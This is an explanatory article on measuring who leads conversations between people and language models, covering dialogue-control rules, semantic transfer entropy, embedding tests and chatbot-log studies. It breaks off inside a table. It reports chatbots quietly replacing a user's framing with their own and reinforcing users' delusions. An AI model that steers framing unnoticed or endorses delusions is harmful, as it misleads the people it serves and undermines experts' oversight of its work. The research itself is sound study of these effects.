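# Who directs the conversation when people work with advanced AI systems

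## What it means to direct a conversation

A large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text in reply to text. People use these models for work that takes many messages, such as analysing data, writing software and drafting reports. In these long conversations someone has to decide what happens next, and whoever does, the person or the model, has the lead. Dialogue researchers use the older term "initiative" for having the lead at a given moment, and they call a conversation "mixed-initiative" when the lead passes between the speakers.

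Suppose a hydrologist asks a model why the water level in one of her six monitoring wells fell in March. The model replies that the shape of the curve suggests sensor drift, explains at length how sensors drift, and offers a script to correct for it. "Yes please," she writes. The model supplies the script and suggests running it on the other five wells too. She replies "OK," and the model returns six corrected series and offers to draft the paragraph of her report attributing the fall to a faulty sensor. She then writes that a neighbouring farm began pumping at the start of March, and tells the model to compare the readings with the farm's pumping log. The model reports that the level began to drop two days after the pump started.

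That makes eight turns, a turn being one message by one speaker. Who directed them?

### Topic, next step, framing and decision

Who directed the conversation depends on which part of it is meant. She set the topic, an unexplained fall at one well, and it stayed the same throughout. The model chose the next step for most of the exchange, proposing the script, a look at the other five wells and the draft paragraph. It also took over the framing, meaning the account of what kind of problem this is, in its first reply. She had asked about water and it answered about a sensor, and everything up to the draft paragraph made sense only if the sensor was at fault. She kept the final decision about what her report would state about the well, in the sense that nobody else could sign the report.

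A person can therefore keep control of the topic and the decision but lose control of the two things in between. If the hydrologist had accepted the draft paragraph, she would still have made the decision, but only about whether to accept a text whose premise she had never examined. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes a common way of checking a system's work, in which the system makes proposals, a person rules on them, and the design makes clear which of the two has authority at each stage. This protects the person's control of the decision, but it does not by itself protect their control of the framing, which is already built into the proposals. Models may also be bad at abandoning a wrong framing. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) cites tests by Laban and colleagues in which language models often committed to assumptions early in a long conversation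 and failed to recover.

A person can also control every step of a conversation while leaving the decision to the model. For example, a manager might tell a model what to do at each step, then paste each result into a report without reading it.

Long before chatbots, dialogue researchers distinguished between leading a discussion and leading the task it serves. In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, Chu-Carroll and Brown give the example of a student who wants to take a certain course to meet a requirement and asks an adviser who teaches it. If the adviser just names the teacher, the student keeps the lead. If the adviser objects that the student lacks the prerequisite, the adviser takes what Chu-Carroll and Brown call dialogue initiative, the lead over what the two are discussing. If the adviser adds that the student should take distributed programming instead,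 the adviser also takes task initiative, the lead over how to get the task done. In a set of dialogues about planning rail shipments, one speaker held the dialogue initiative and the other held the task initiative in about a quarter of the turns. In nearly all of those turns, the manager led the planning while the manager's partner led the discussion.

Even trained readers find it hard to tell who holds the task initiative and who holds the dialogue initiative. Three coders who labelled a tenth of those dialogues reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. Chu-Carroll and Brown attribute the lower figure partly to lopsided data, since one speaker held the task initiative in almost every turn. They may be right, but the coders still agreed less about the kind of initiative that matters more to an expert at work.

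A steering attempt is a turn that proposes a continuation, like each of the model's closing questions in the example. Uptake is the share of those attempts that the other speaker follows. The hydrologist followed two of three. Conversational steering occurs when one speaker's turns change where the conversation goes. It is unrelated to activation steering, a technique in which researchers alter the numbers inside a running model to change what it writes.

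### Control by type of utterance

How would a researcher code the hydrologist's exchange? The standard method comes from Whittaker and Stenton (1988), in *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues*, who transcribed four telephone calls, 450 turns in all, between clients with software trouble and an expert. They sorted every utterance into four types. Assertions state facts, and "yes" or "no" in answer to a question counts as one. Commands aim to get the other person to act, including polite ones such as "what I would do if I were you". Questions aim to get information. Prompts, such as "yeah" or "uh-huh", have no content of their own. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, took over the types and set out the rules for who has control:

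| Type of utterance | Who has control |
|---|---|
| Assertion | The speaker, unless it answers a question |
| Command | The speaker |
| Question | The speaker, unless it responds to a question or command |
| Prompt | The other person |

Whittaker and Stenton applied the rules only to the last utterance in each turn, a restriction that matters a great deal for chatbots.

In the example, the hydrologist opens with a question, so she has control. The model's explanation is an assertion that answers her question, so she would keep control if the message stopped there. But the message ends with an offer phrased as a question, which doesn't respond to what she asked, so control passes to the model. (If the model had asked which sensor she uses, that would have been a clarification, and she would have kept control.) Her "yes please" is an assertion that answers a question, so the model keeps control.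 The suggestion to run the script on the other wells is a polite command, so the model keeps control again. "OK" is a prompt, which leaves control with the model, as does the question about the draft paragraph. The model has then had control for five turns in a row. The hydrologist takes it back in her next message, which states a fact and ends with a command.

The final turn exposes a problem with the rules. The model reports the result of the comparison, which is an assertion made in response to a command, but the exception for assertions covers only answers to questions. Read literally, the rules assign control to the model for doing exactly what she told it to do. This hardly mattered on the telephone in 1988, since people mostly carried out a command by typing at a machine and giving a brief acknowledgement. In chat, people give commands and get paragraphs back, so the rules would count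 the model as leading in many turns where nobody would say it was. Anyone who applies them to new transcripts has to fix the rule for assertions first.

The results from human callers still make a useful baseline. One speaker kept control for long stretches, averaging 6.63 turns according to Whittaker and Stenton, though Walker and Whittaker later gave 8.03 for the same four calls. Of the 56 shifts of control, 38% followed a prompt by the person in control and 27% followed a repetition or summary, so in most cases the person in control had signalled that they had nothing to add. The remaining 36% were interruptions. Nine in ten of these stayed on the same topic, so control often changes without a change of topic. Some interruptions supplied what Whittaker and Stenton call vital facts, such as the hydrologist's farm, which the client believed the expert did not know.

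In each call, the client started all the early topics while describing the problem, and the expert started all the later ones while directing the solution. A hydrologist who brings a problem to a model is in the client's position, however much she knows about wells. If the pattern in human calls carries over, the model should increasingly take the lead as the conversation goes on, for reasons unrelated to how advanced it is. A study that finds models leading late in conversations has to account for this pattern.

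Who controls a conversation depends heavily on what each person is assumed to know. Walker and Whittaker coded 1,862 turns from four sets of dialogues. The expert controlled 60% of turns in calls for financial advice and 51% in calls for software advice. When an instructor talked an apprentice through assembling a plastic water pump, the instructor controlled 91%. Both assumed that the instructor knew the whole procedure, so the apprentice had reason to take over only when something went wrong with the pump, which the instructor could not see. Apprentices therefore made 73% of the interruptions in those dialogues, while clients made only 29% in the advice calls. Walker and Whittaker observe that a listener can take control at any point, so whoever has control has it because the other person allows it.

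They also conclude that a listener who does not interrupt is signalling that he or she does not disagree. This seems fair when both people are paying attention. It does not hold for the hydrologist's "OK", which meant only that she had not yet thought about the farm.

The 1988 rules also don't measure outcomes. *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (Sharma, Rao and colleagues, 2024) compares a model that asks a designer what type of legs a chair should have with one that asks whether the legs should be wooden, and then argues for wood. The rules score the two questions alike, although the second expresses a preference instead of leaving the choice to the designer. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at the finished design. They had pairs of human interior designers agree on a chair in 83 conversations, then asked each designer which parts they had influenced, which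 their partner had influenced and which they had settled together. The answers measure who shaped the design, which may not be the person who controlled the conversation. Where designers were dissatisfied with a part, they had had little influence over it in 42.7% of cases and much influence in 26.3%.

### A study of user initiative in 2021

The rules from the telephone calls assign control entirely to one speaker or the other. Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, objected that social bots of the time led alone, asking question after question, while task assistants only responded. They graded a user's initiative by how much a reply changes the course of the conversation. Answering yes or no to a yes/no question counts as none. Naming an animal when the bot asks for a favourite counts as low, volunteering a plan to buy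 a dog as medium, and asking a question or giving a command as high. A fifth level, abrupt, covers users who are clearly frustrated. On this scale, the hydrologist's "yes please" is none and her order to check the pumping log is high.

Grading hundreds of thousands of turns by hand is impractical, so Hardy and colleagues used three automatic proxies for initiative: the length of the user's utterance, the number of noun phrases in it, and the diversity of responses, which they estimated from how low a probability a language model assigned to each reply. All three rose with initiative in 245 turns that the researchers had labelled themselves, though only 20 of those turns showed high initiative.

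They then changed the behaviour of a bot that talked with owners of Amazon's Alexa devices. Statements drew longer replies than questions (4.36 words against 3.55). Back-channelling, where the bot answers only "I see" or "mm-hmm", worked best in moderation. When the bot back-channelled on a third of turns, replies grew from 4.11 to 4.39 words and all three measures peaked, although the gain in noun phrases was not statistically significant. When it did so on every turn, the gains shrank, and some users began to say "yep" back or repeat themselves. Graduate students who labelled a small sample without knowing the purpose agreed that the changes raised users' initiative, but in their labels the bot's personal opinions moved the most users up from low initiative.

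These effects are small, less than one word per reply, and the bot had to give up asking questions to produce them. Their direction is still relevant to later models, because speakers keep the lead by continuing to ask questions and give the other person room when they stop. The measures are harder to apply to later models. Reply length worked because Alexa users were answering a bot in four words. But an expert can take the lead by typing "check the log", while a model that writes six hundred words on sensor drift may only be answering, so the amount each side writes is a poor guide to who is leading. *Describing conversational dominance* (Itakura, 2001) separates the sequential, participatory and quantitative sides of dominance between human speakers and finds that the sequential side, how turns follow on one another, is the most salient.

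### The uneven form of chat

A person decides whether to start a conversation with a model and can leave at any time, while the model usually writes most of the words. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) describe how people kept ultimate control over when a chat began and ended, even when the chatbot wrote the opening line. Being able to leave gives a person real power, but it is a blunt way to direct a conversation, and someone with a deadline and a half-finished analysis will not often use it.

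Training encourages models to answer questions. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, which teaches it to continue documents but not to act as an assistant. They then train it on example conversations in which one party asks and the other replies, and adjust it towards the kinds of reply that raters prefer. By the control rules, a model that answers questions and then stops never has the lead. The robot study *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) shows something like this default. When an ordinary language model spoke for the robot, people opened 2.3 exchanges per trial and the robot opened 0.9. With a system designed to negotiate over who does what, the robot opened 3.6 and people opened 2.9.

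A closing question or offer does the same thing in one sentence. In *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Traum compares initiative to tempo in chess, where a player who has it can pursue his own plan instead of having to answer the opponent's last move. He also asks whether a system that has just answered should yield the turn or go on to make a follow-up suggestion. In TRAINS-93, a rail-planning program, this depended on who already had the initiative, so the system was to answer and stop if it didn't have it. Many chatbots today answer and then offer more even when the user has the initiative. The user doesn't have to accept, but accepting takes only a word or two, while declining usually means coming up with a plan.

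A chatbot's offers come partly from training and partly from explicit instructions. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, instructed the control group's chatbot to propose a next step to move the conversation forward, and to bring up a new topic if the user seemed to be running out of things to say. It also told the chatbot not to ask a question on every turn and to let the user explore new directions. Whoever writes such instructions, which users normally never see, influences who leads the conversation.

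*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in ordinary use, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. This is evidence that the model's suggestions influence the next step, but it doesn't show who framed the problem or made the decision. A finer measure of influence wouldn't show that by itself either. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026), for example, measures influence by how well one speaker's words predict the other's. For an expert who is supposed to oversee a model's work, unknowingly adopting a wrong framing is much riskier than following many suggested next steps. So has the lead moved towards the model as systems advanced, and what is the evidence? If it has moved, was it the lead over the topic, the next step, the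 framing or the decision?

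## Calculating who leads from the words of a dialogue

Goodall and colleagues proposed semantic transfer entropy (STE) as a measure of influence. Unlike counting how often people accept a chatbot's suggestions, calculating STE doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as a suggestion or an acceptance. The idea is that the model has had some influence on the user's words if its earlier turns help predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own earlier turns already predict. The same calculation in the other direction gives the user's influence on the model, and the difference between the two is a possible measure of who leads.

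### Influence as better prediction

The predictions come from a second language model that took no part in the conversation. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that someone in fact wrote gives the probability of the whole turn. Researchers usually express this as a cost in bits: a turn with a probability of one in 2^k costs k bits, so surprising turns cost more. Goodall and colleagues calculate the cost of each turn twice, once with the whole conversation available and once with the partner's recent turns hidden. The saving, divided by the number of tokens in the turn, is the partner's influence:

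STE(Y→X) = mean of [log₂ p(x | X⁻, Y⁻, Z⁻) − log₂ p(x | X⁻, Z⁻)] / n

X is the speaker whose words the language model predicts, and Y is the partner whose influence is being measured. X's next turn is x, and n is its length in tokens. X⁻ stands for X's earlier turns, Y⁻ for Y's turns within a recent window, and Z⁻ for anything other participants wrote, which is empty in a two-party chat. The probability the model assigns is p, and the upright bar means "given". The mean covers all of X's turns that follow at least one turn by Y within the window.

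In an invented example, the hydrologist answers the model's suggestion to run its script on the other wells with "please run the drift script on the other wells too" instead of "OK". Her message, counted as ten tokens, takes 42 bits to encode when the model's turns are hidden and 30 when they are available, because the model has just mentioned drift, the script and the other wells. The 12-bit difference means that the model's turns make her message about 4,000 times more probable, and it equals 1.2 bits per token. The table also shows the reverse direction, for a 200-token reply from the model.

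| Turn to predict | Tokens | Bits without the partner's turns | Bits with them | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist's request | 10 | 42 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Model's reply | 200 | 300 | 260 | 0.2 |

The difference is 1.0 bit per token in the model's favour, so on this calculation the model leads.

Her message about the farm would score very differently, because nothing in the model's talk of sensors helps to predict that a neighbour began pumping in March. It may even make the sentence less probable, in which case the value for that turn is negative. The model's next reply, about the pumping log, depends heavily on what she wrote. STE would therefore probably give her the lead in the final exchange. This is an improvement on the control rules from 1988, which, read literally, gave the lead to the model because it carried out her order.

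Goodall and colleagues hide the partner's turns with a technique called attention masking. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each token draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. They block only the attention from the turn they are predicting to the partner's recent tokens. Deleting the partner's turns, though simpler, would shift the position of everything after them and leave the remaining turns without the messages they reply to.

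Because this design keeps the hydrologist's own earlier turns visible, STE captures new influence on her next turn but largely misses framing she has already absorbed from the model. Suppose she picks up the word "drift" from the model in her second message and uses it in every message afterwards. STE counts the first use as the model's influence. After that, her own history predicts the word, so STE attributes little of it to the model, even though the whole analysis now rests on a premise that came from the model.

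### Debates, persuasion and counselling

Goodall and colleagues first tested the measure on 3,000 debates of 20 turns each, which they had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write between speakers who were either rigid or flexible in their thinking. Flexible speakers had more influence on their partners (0.52 bits per token against 0.46), and the partner's own style made no difference. The gap is small, and the same model wrote both speakers as instructed, so the result only shows that STE responds to a difference deliberately built into the dialogues. It also shows that influence in this sense is very different from dominance, since a speaker who repeats one position whatever the other says may well decide what both of them talk about, yet score low.

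The second test used 300 conversations in which one person tried to get another to donate to charity. Influence from persuader to listener averaged 1.70 bits per token, against 0.05 in reverse, and the persuader had the higher figure in 98% of conversations. This is roughly what a measure of who leads should show, since the persuader came with a purpose and the listener didn't. But the amount of influence was unrelated to whether the listener donated (p = 0.84). It was also lower in conversations where the persuader told personal stories or appealed to the charity's credentials. Goodall and colleagues suggest that such material is self-contained, so it gives little basis for predicting the reply. A chatbot's lecture on how sensors drift is self-contained in the same way, so it could change the hydrologist's mind while adding very little to the measured influence.

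The third test, the most interesting one for expert work, covered 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the therapist tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing. Therapists in the high-quality sessions steered their clients much less and followed them a little more than those in the low-quality sessions. Influence from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in the 23 low-quality sessions and 0.76 in the 110 high-quality ones. Subtracting the reported differences between the two directions puts the client's influence on the therapist at about 0.19 in the low-quality sessions and 0.30 in the high-quality ones.

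Given the therapy's purpose, less influence by the therapist marks better practice here. When a therapist confronts or advises a client, the client responds to that, and the reply is easy to predict. The answer to an open question is harder to predict because it depends on the client's life. Goodall and colleagues describe good sessions as informationally symmetric, but that seems too strong when the therapist still had about two and a half times as much influence as the client.

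The lesson only partly applies to experts. When the hydrologist asks for a fact she doesn't have, the answer should affect what she writes next. But the model should have little influence where the work depends on her own judgement, such as when she decides what kind of problem the falling water level is. Averaging the model's influence over a whole conversation combines these two cases.

Goodall and colleagues repeated the analyses with other predictors, and all these results kept their direction, although with one predictor the counselling result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The values changed, however. The figure for persuaders was 1.70 with LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and 2.61 with the larger Mistral-7B. Values from studies that use different predictors therefore aren't directly comparable.

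### Asymmetries with other causes

Turn length is the most obvious problem in chat. In the invented example the model leads by 1.2 to 0.2 bits per token. But count bits per turn instead, and the hydrologist's words saved 40 bits on the model's reply while the model's words saved only 12 on hers, so she leads. Neither way of counting is wrong. Between people who write turns of similar length the choice hardly matters, but when one side writes ten words and the other two hundred, it can decide the answer. Length was strongly related to STE even in the persuasion dialogues, where Goodall and colleagues had to adjust for it. (Their regression confirms a large gap between the roles, but the label in the published table attaches the lower influence to the wrong role, which looks like a slip.)

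An older measure had the same problem. Xu and Reitter (2016), in *Entropy Converges Between Dialogue Participants*, calculated the average unpredictability per word of each sentence in 1,126 American telephone calls and 1,346 British conversations. Whoever introduced a topic began with less predictable sentences than the other speaker, and the two drew closer as the topic went on. This pattern may indicate who is leading, but sentence length may explain part of it, because longer sentences are less predictable per word. When Xu and Reitter divided each sentence's unpredictability by the average for sentences of its length, the responder's still rose through the topic, but the fall in the initiator's was no longer significant.

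Measured influence also has a ceiling, because a partner's turns can't save more bits than a turn takes to encode without them. In the example, the model's reply takes only 1.5 bits per token with the hydrologist's turns hidden, so her influence on it could never exceed 1.5, even if she dictated every word. Her own sentence takes 4.2 bits per token, which leaves far more room for influence. The ceiling can't explain the gap in the persuasion dialogues, where the listener's words saved only 0.05 bits per token and the persuader's turns still took about 3.9 with those words visible. But chatbots tend to write fluent, conventional prose, which is easy for another language model to predict. If newer models write more or less predictably than older ones, a comparison of generations could show a change in who leads when only the style has changed.

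Speaking order is harder to separate from leading. In the synthetic debates between a rigid and a flexible speaker, Goodall and colleagues alternated who spoke first so that speaking order would not favour either style. This is not possible in the persuasion dialogues, because the persuader wants a donation and so has to open the conversation by raising the subject.

Masking itself may inflate the figures. In a separate experiment on student essays, Goodall and colleagues compared masking a text with deleting it, and masking inflated their estimates by more than five bits per token, about twice the largest average STE in the paper. They attribute the inflation to shifted word positions, and argue that it can't affect STE because both of its predictions use the same sequence of words. But their masked essay comparisons also used one sequence throughout, so their explanation doesn't rule out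 an effect on STE. A simple check would be to mask the same amount of irrelevant text and see whether the estimates still rise.

Copied text can make STE misidentify who is leading. Suppose the hydrologist pastes the model's draft paragraph back into the chat and adds "too long". Almost every token in her message already appears in the model's last turn, so the model's measured influence on her is very high. But she is instructing the model to shorten the draft, and it will. Anyone who applies STE to working conversations would have to remove pasted text first.

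STE also fails to separate requests for clarification, suggestions and commands, which dialogue researchers have always distinguished. The model may ask which type of sensor the user has, and she names it. It may propose a script, and she accepts, repeating the model's wording. Or she may order a comparison, and the model carries it out. In each case one party's words help to predict the other's, so all three can get similar scores. The scores also don't show who could have refused or who keeps responsibility for the work, which ratings of task agency such as the Human Agency Scale are intended to measure.

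These difficulties arise because predicting something is different from causing it. STE is closely related to Granger causality, a test from economics. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) notes that the two measures are mathematically equivalent for Gaussian series that depend on each other linearly. In both, a common cause can look like influence. If the standard procedure for a faulty well is to check its neighbours, the hydrologist might have asked for that whatever the model suggested, but STE would still count the request as the model's influence. Goodall and colleagues accept that a causal reading requires that there be no hidden common cause. It also requires the statistics of the conversation to stay stable throughout, which is doubtful when people move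 from describing a problem to solving it.

An experiment can better test influence in at least one direction, from the person to the model. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a replay test in which researchers rewrote individual user turns in conversations about a board-based task and ran the assistant again. When they turned a user's assessment of a possible move into a request for the solution, the assistant began to give the correct answer in 155 of 343 pairs and stopped giving it in 10. The opposite rewrite removed the answer in 98 of 384 pairs and added it in 14. This is causal evidence that the way people phrase a turn changes how much of the task the model takes over. Testing the model's influence on people is much harder, because researchers can't return the hydrologist to her third message with no memory of her first attempt.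 They have to give different people different replies instead.

### Paths through an embedding space

Other methods use embeddings instead of token probabilities to track how each speaker's meaning changes. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list marks a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a speaker's turns trace a path through that space. The distance between two texts is usually measured by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, which usually means that the texts have little in common.

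To track a conversation, researchers can calculate how far each turn lies from the opening context, here the hydrologist's question about her well. Suppose the model's replies lie at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and her own next three messages at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. She arrives where the model already was, one step later. A lead-lag test checks whether such a pattern holds up statistically:

uₜ = a + b·uₜ₋₁ + c·mₜ₋₁

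Here uₜ is the distance of the user's message in exchange t, uₜ₋₁ that of her previous message, and mₜ₋₁ that of the model's previous reply. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the equation to the data. If c is clearly above zero, the model's movements help predict hers. A matching equation with the roles swapped tests whether hers help predict the model's. This is Granger's test again, applied to positions. An eight-turn chat has only four points per speaker, far too few to estimate three constants, so researchers have to pool many conversations.

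Distance from the opening question also leaves out direction. The sensor and the neighbour's pump might both lie 0.5 from that question, but on opposite sides of it. The hydrologist's message about the farm, her one real change of course, could then look as if she were following the model. Also measuring the distance between the two speakers' messages would show that she wasn't. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) used embeddings in a voice experiment to examine how far a model's turns converged on the user's.

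Three reasonable ways to measure who departs from the current subject gave three different answers in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026). The study took 199 moments from staged meetings in which a team designs a remote control, and compared what the human project manager said next with what Llama 3.1 8B, another small Meta model, produced from the preceding turns. In embedding space, the humans moved further from the context (a median distance of 0.74 against 0.59). When Khan and colleagues compared the texts by their words, giving rare words more weight, the difference vanished. When they compared the mix of topics, using a statistical model of which words occur together, Llama had moved further (0.74 against 0.54).

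Khan and colleagues also tried to measure directiveness itself. They trained a classifier on 197 synthetic examples of directive and open-ended remarks, then checked it against human judgements of 100 utterances from the meetings. The classifier agreed with the human judgements no better than chance (kappa = -0.02), and the researchers rightly declined to interpret its scores. A classifier that performs well on invented commands may be useless on real ones, because a remark like "maybe we should look at the buttons" can be an order depending on who says it.

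### What researchers have calculated for people and chatbots

Goodall and colleagues mention human-AI collaboration only as a possible application of STE. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have calculated STE for conversations between people and language models, or to have used any test of directed influence to compare older models with newer ones or to examine expert users. A few studies come close by testing influence on something narrower than a speaker's whole choice of words, or by measuring how far the speakers' language converges.

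The closest study is *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each endorsement raises the odds of further endorsements by either speaker, and this effect fades at a rate estimated from the data. The model fit much worse without the chatbot's influence on the human (p < 0.001).

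Who leads in these conversations depends on how far ahead one looks. The person appears to lead if one looks only at the next message, because a delusional message from the person had a far stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than one from the chatbot had on the person (5.68 against 1.25 on a log-odds scale). But the person's effect halved in about half a turn, while the chatbot's took 0.8 of a turn, and after roughly two turns the chatbot's effect was larger.

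The largest accumulated effect, however, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which averaged 1.09 on the same scale, against 0.38 for chatbot on person and 0.24 for person on chatbot. STE can't detect this kind of persistence, because it subtracts whatever a speaker's own history already predicts. If something similar happens with ordinary mistakes, a model that has once written "sensor drift" may keep to it mainly because it wrote it before, and the hydrologist would have to push harder each time to get it off the subject. The data don't establish this, since most of the 19 people came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The labels are also imperfect, as at least two of three human raters disagreed with the program on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional.

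*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) applied lead-lag tests to mood. Its cross-lagged panel models, which fit both equations across many conversations at once, related the sentiment of each speaker's turns to what both had written before. People and the chatbot influenced each other, and the chatbot affected people more when the topic was negative. Influencing sentiment is very different from deciding the next step of an analysis, but the result suggests that the balance of influence varies with the topic even when the chatbot stays the same.

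Research on conversations between two language models uses a better baseline than most of these methods do. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compares how a model writes when paired with a different model and when paired with a copy of itself, and treats the difference as the partner's influence. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, strongly influenced how much its partners wrote about being an AI, used bold type and tried to end the conversation. A person can't be paired with a copy of herself, but researchers could have the same person work with several models and compare her turns. That would control for her habits, which are part of what STE tries to remove statistically.

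In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) found that in everyday conversations ChatGPT adopts its users' words more than they adopt its words. She used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The score for a word is the chance that a reply contains it when the previous turn did, minus the chance that any reply contains it. If a model uses "well" in 30% of its replies overall but in 75% of its replies to messages containing "well", it scores 0.45. For common nouns in English, ChatGPT averaged 0.44 and its users 0.14, which is close to the 0.10 to 0.13 between humans. ChatGPT also adapted more than its users in function words such as pronouns and articles, and the imbalance held in all eight languages she examined.

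By this measure, the user leads and the model follows. But much of the imbalance may come from users asking questions and ChatGPT answering them, since a reply to a question about wells can hardly avoid the word. The hydrologist's case fits the result, because she supplied the topic and the model took up her vocabulary. The model still replaced her problem with one about a sensor, so a model can adopt a user's words while changing the framing.

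*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) is the only study here that compares generations of models. Mitiaeva and Xiao scored how closely each turn resembled the one before it in 15,881 longer WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and its preview version, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini. The score averages similarity in vocabulary, the rate of function words, markers of rapport such as "please" and "thanks", and emotional tone. Resemblance fell over the course of conversations, more steeply in the model's replies than in the user's. GPT-3.5 kept the closest resemblance, while GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o showed the steepest declines.

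The evidence is too weak to conclude that later models followed their users less as conversations went on. The vocabulary part of the score divides the number of words two turns share by the number of different words in both combined, so a model that writes longer replies scores lower even if it repeats everything the user wrote. Mitiaeva and Xiao report that their main regression results hold when they control for turn length, but those results concern what predicts resemblance, and their comparison of model generations consists only of plotted curves. Blevins, whose score accounts for how often a speaker uses a word anyway, found no consistent trend over the course of conversations from the same collection. Her conversations were shorter, though, and included only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

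Another weakness of the comparison is that users were not randomly assigned to models. People who chose GPT-4o may have brought different work to it, or had more practice with chatbots, than those who used GPT-3.5. All the models compared are also older than GPT-5. A reply that is less similar to the user's last message may mean that the model is taking the lead, or only that the reply contains new information.

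## Records of everyday chatbot use

WildChat users knew that their conversations would be shared, which may have changed what they wrote. Karnam and colleagues instead asked people to donate conversations they had already had with ChatGPT. The team recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site where researchers find paid participants. European data-protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and the participants requested their histories and shared them with the team. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain 138,231 conversations with 825,672 turns, counting a prompt and its reply as one turn.

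These people were heavy users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 of the 2.6 million users in a later release of WildChat met that standard. Half lived in the United States and the rest in four European countries, and three in ten paid for ChatGPT. They asked most often about health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%). Some were presumably experts in what they asked about, but Karnam and colleagues don't separate them from the others.

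### Suggestions that people followed or passed over

To find out who was directing the conversation, Karnam and colleagues gave GPT-4o the model's messages and the user's replies. GPT-4o then judged the fixed statement that the user had accepted the model's proposed follow-up or provided the information it asked for. If the statement was true, the label was "entailment", a term from research on whether one text implies another. The label was "contradiction" if the user didn't follow a suggestion the model had made, and "neutral" if the model had made no suggestion. Only follow-up questions and requests at the end of a message counted as suggestions.

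In the donated conversations, the model made a suggestion in 42.9% of exchanges. Users followed the suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and passed it over in 24.6%, which means they followed about 43% of the suggestions made (18.3 / 42.9).

True uptake was probably lower still. The labels cover only replies that the user answered, so they leave out the last reply in every conversation, including any suggestion the user read before leaving. In an average conversation of six exchanges, the user answered five replies but not the sixth. If the last reply is as likely as the others to contain a suggestion, and leaving counts as declining it, uptake in such a conversation falls from 43% to about 36%.

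GPT-4o also made many mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 262 exchanges from 50 conversations by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and GPT-4o matched their labels 75% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other more often. Their kappa was 0.83, which means they agreed on roughly 90% of exchanges if they used the three labels about as often as GPT-4o did. Karnam and colleagues argue that people found the task almost as hard as GPT-4o did, because 0.83 is not far above GPT-4o's accuracy, but the two numbers aren't comparable because kappa discounts chance agreement and accuracy doesn't.

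These mistakes matter more for whole conversations than for single exchanges, because Karnam and colleagues put a conversation in the "followed" group if it contained even one followed suggestion. If GPT-4o wrongly labeled 3% of exchanges as containing a followed suggestion, 9% of conversations with three exchanges and 31% of those with twelve would land in that group by mistake. Karnam and colleagues don't report which labels GPT-4o tended to confuse, so readers can't correct for this.

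GPT-4o also labelled the role the user gave ChatGPT in each exchange as adviser (offering expertise), assistant (carrying out instructions) or companion (making conversation or giving emotional support). Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of companion conversations, 34.4% of assistant conversations and 25.3% of adviser conversations. ChatGPT made suggestions but the user followed none in 55.6% of adviser conversations, compared with 30.1% of assistant conversations.

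The adviser figure is, for now, weak evidence that people who consult a model for its expertise are choosy about what it proposes next, though it would be good news if they were. If each conversation had only one role, these shares would imply that users passed over every suggestion in at least 40% of all conversations, but the overall figure is 30.2%. Roles can change during a conversation, so some conversations may be counted under several roles. That could explain the gap, but someone still needs to check.

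### The rise after GPT-4o

In their introduction, Karnam and colleagues report that people followed at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and in almost 50% afterwards. In their results section, they tie the same percentages to a graph of the average share of exchanges per participant. They also write that conversations without any suggestion remained the majority throughout. If the percentages refer to conversations, that leaves almost none in which people received suggestions but followed none of them. That reading is still more plausible, since people followed suggestions in only 18.3% of exchanges overall, but the paper needs a correction somewhere.

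Even if the percentages do refer to conversations, longer conversations alone could produce such a rise, without people becoming any more willing to follow the model. If a person follows a suggestion in any one exchange with probability p, the share of conversations of n exchanges with at least one followed suggestion is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, the share is 14% for three exchanges and 46% for twelve.

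The chance p is how often the model makes a suggestion (attempts) multiplied by how often the user follows one (uptake). The invented numbers below show how a change in any one of attempts, uptake or length could produce about the same rise.

| What changes | Replies with a suggestion | Uptake | Replies the user answers | Conversations with a followed suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
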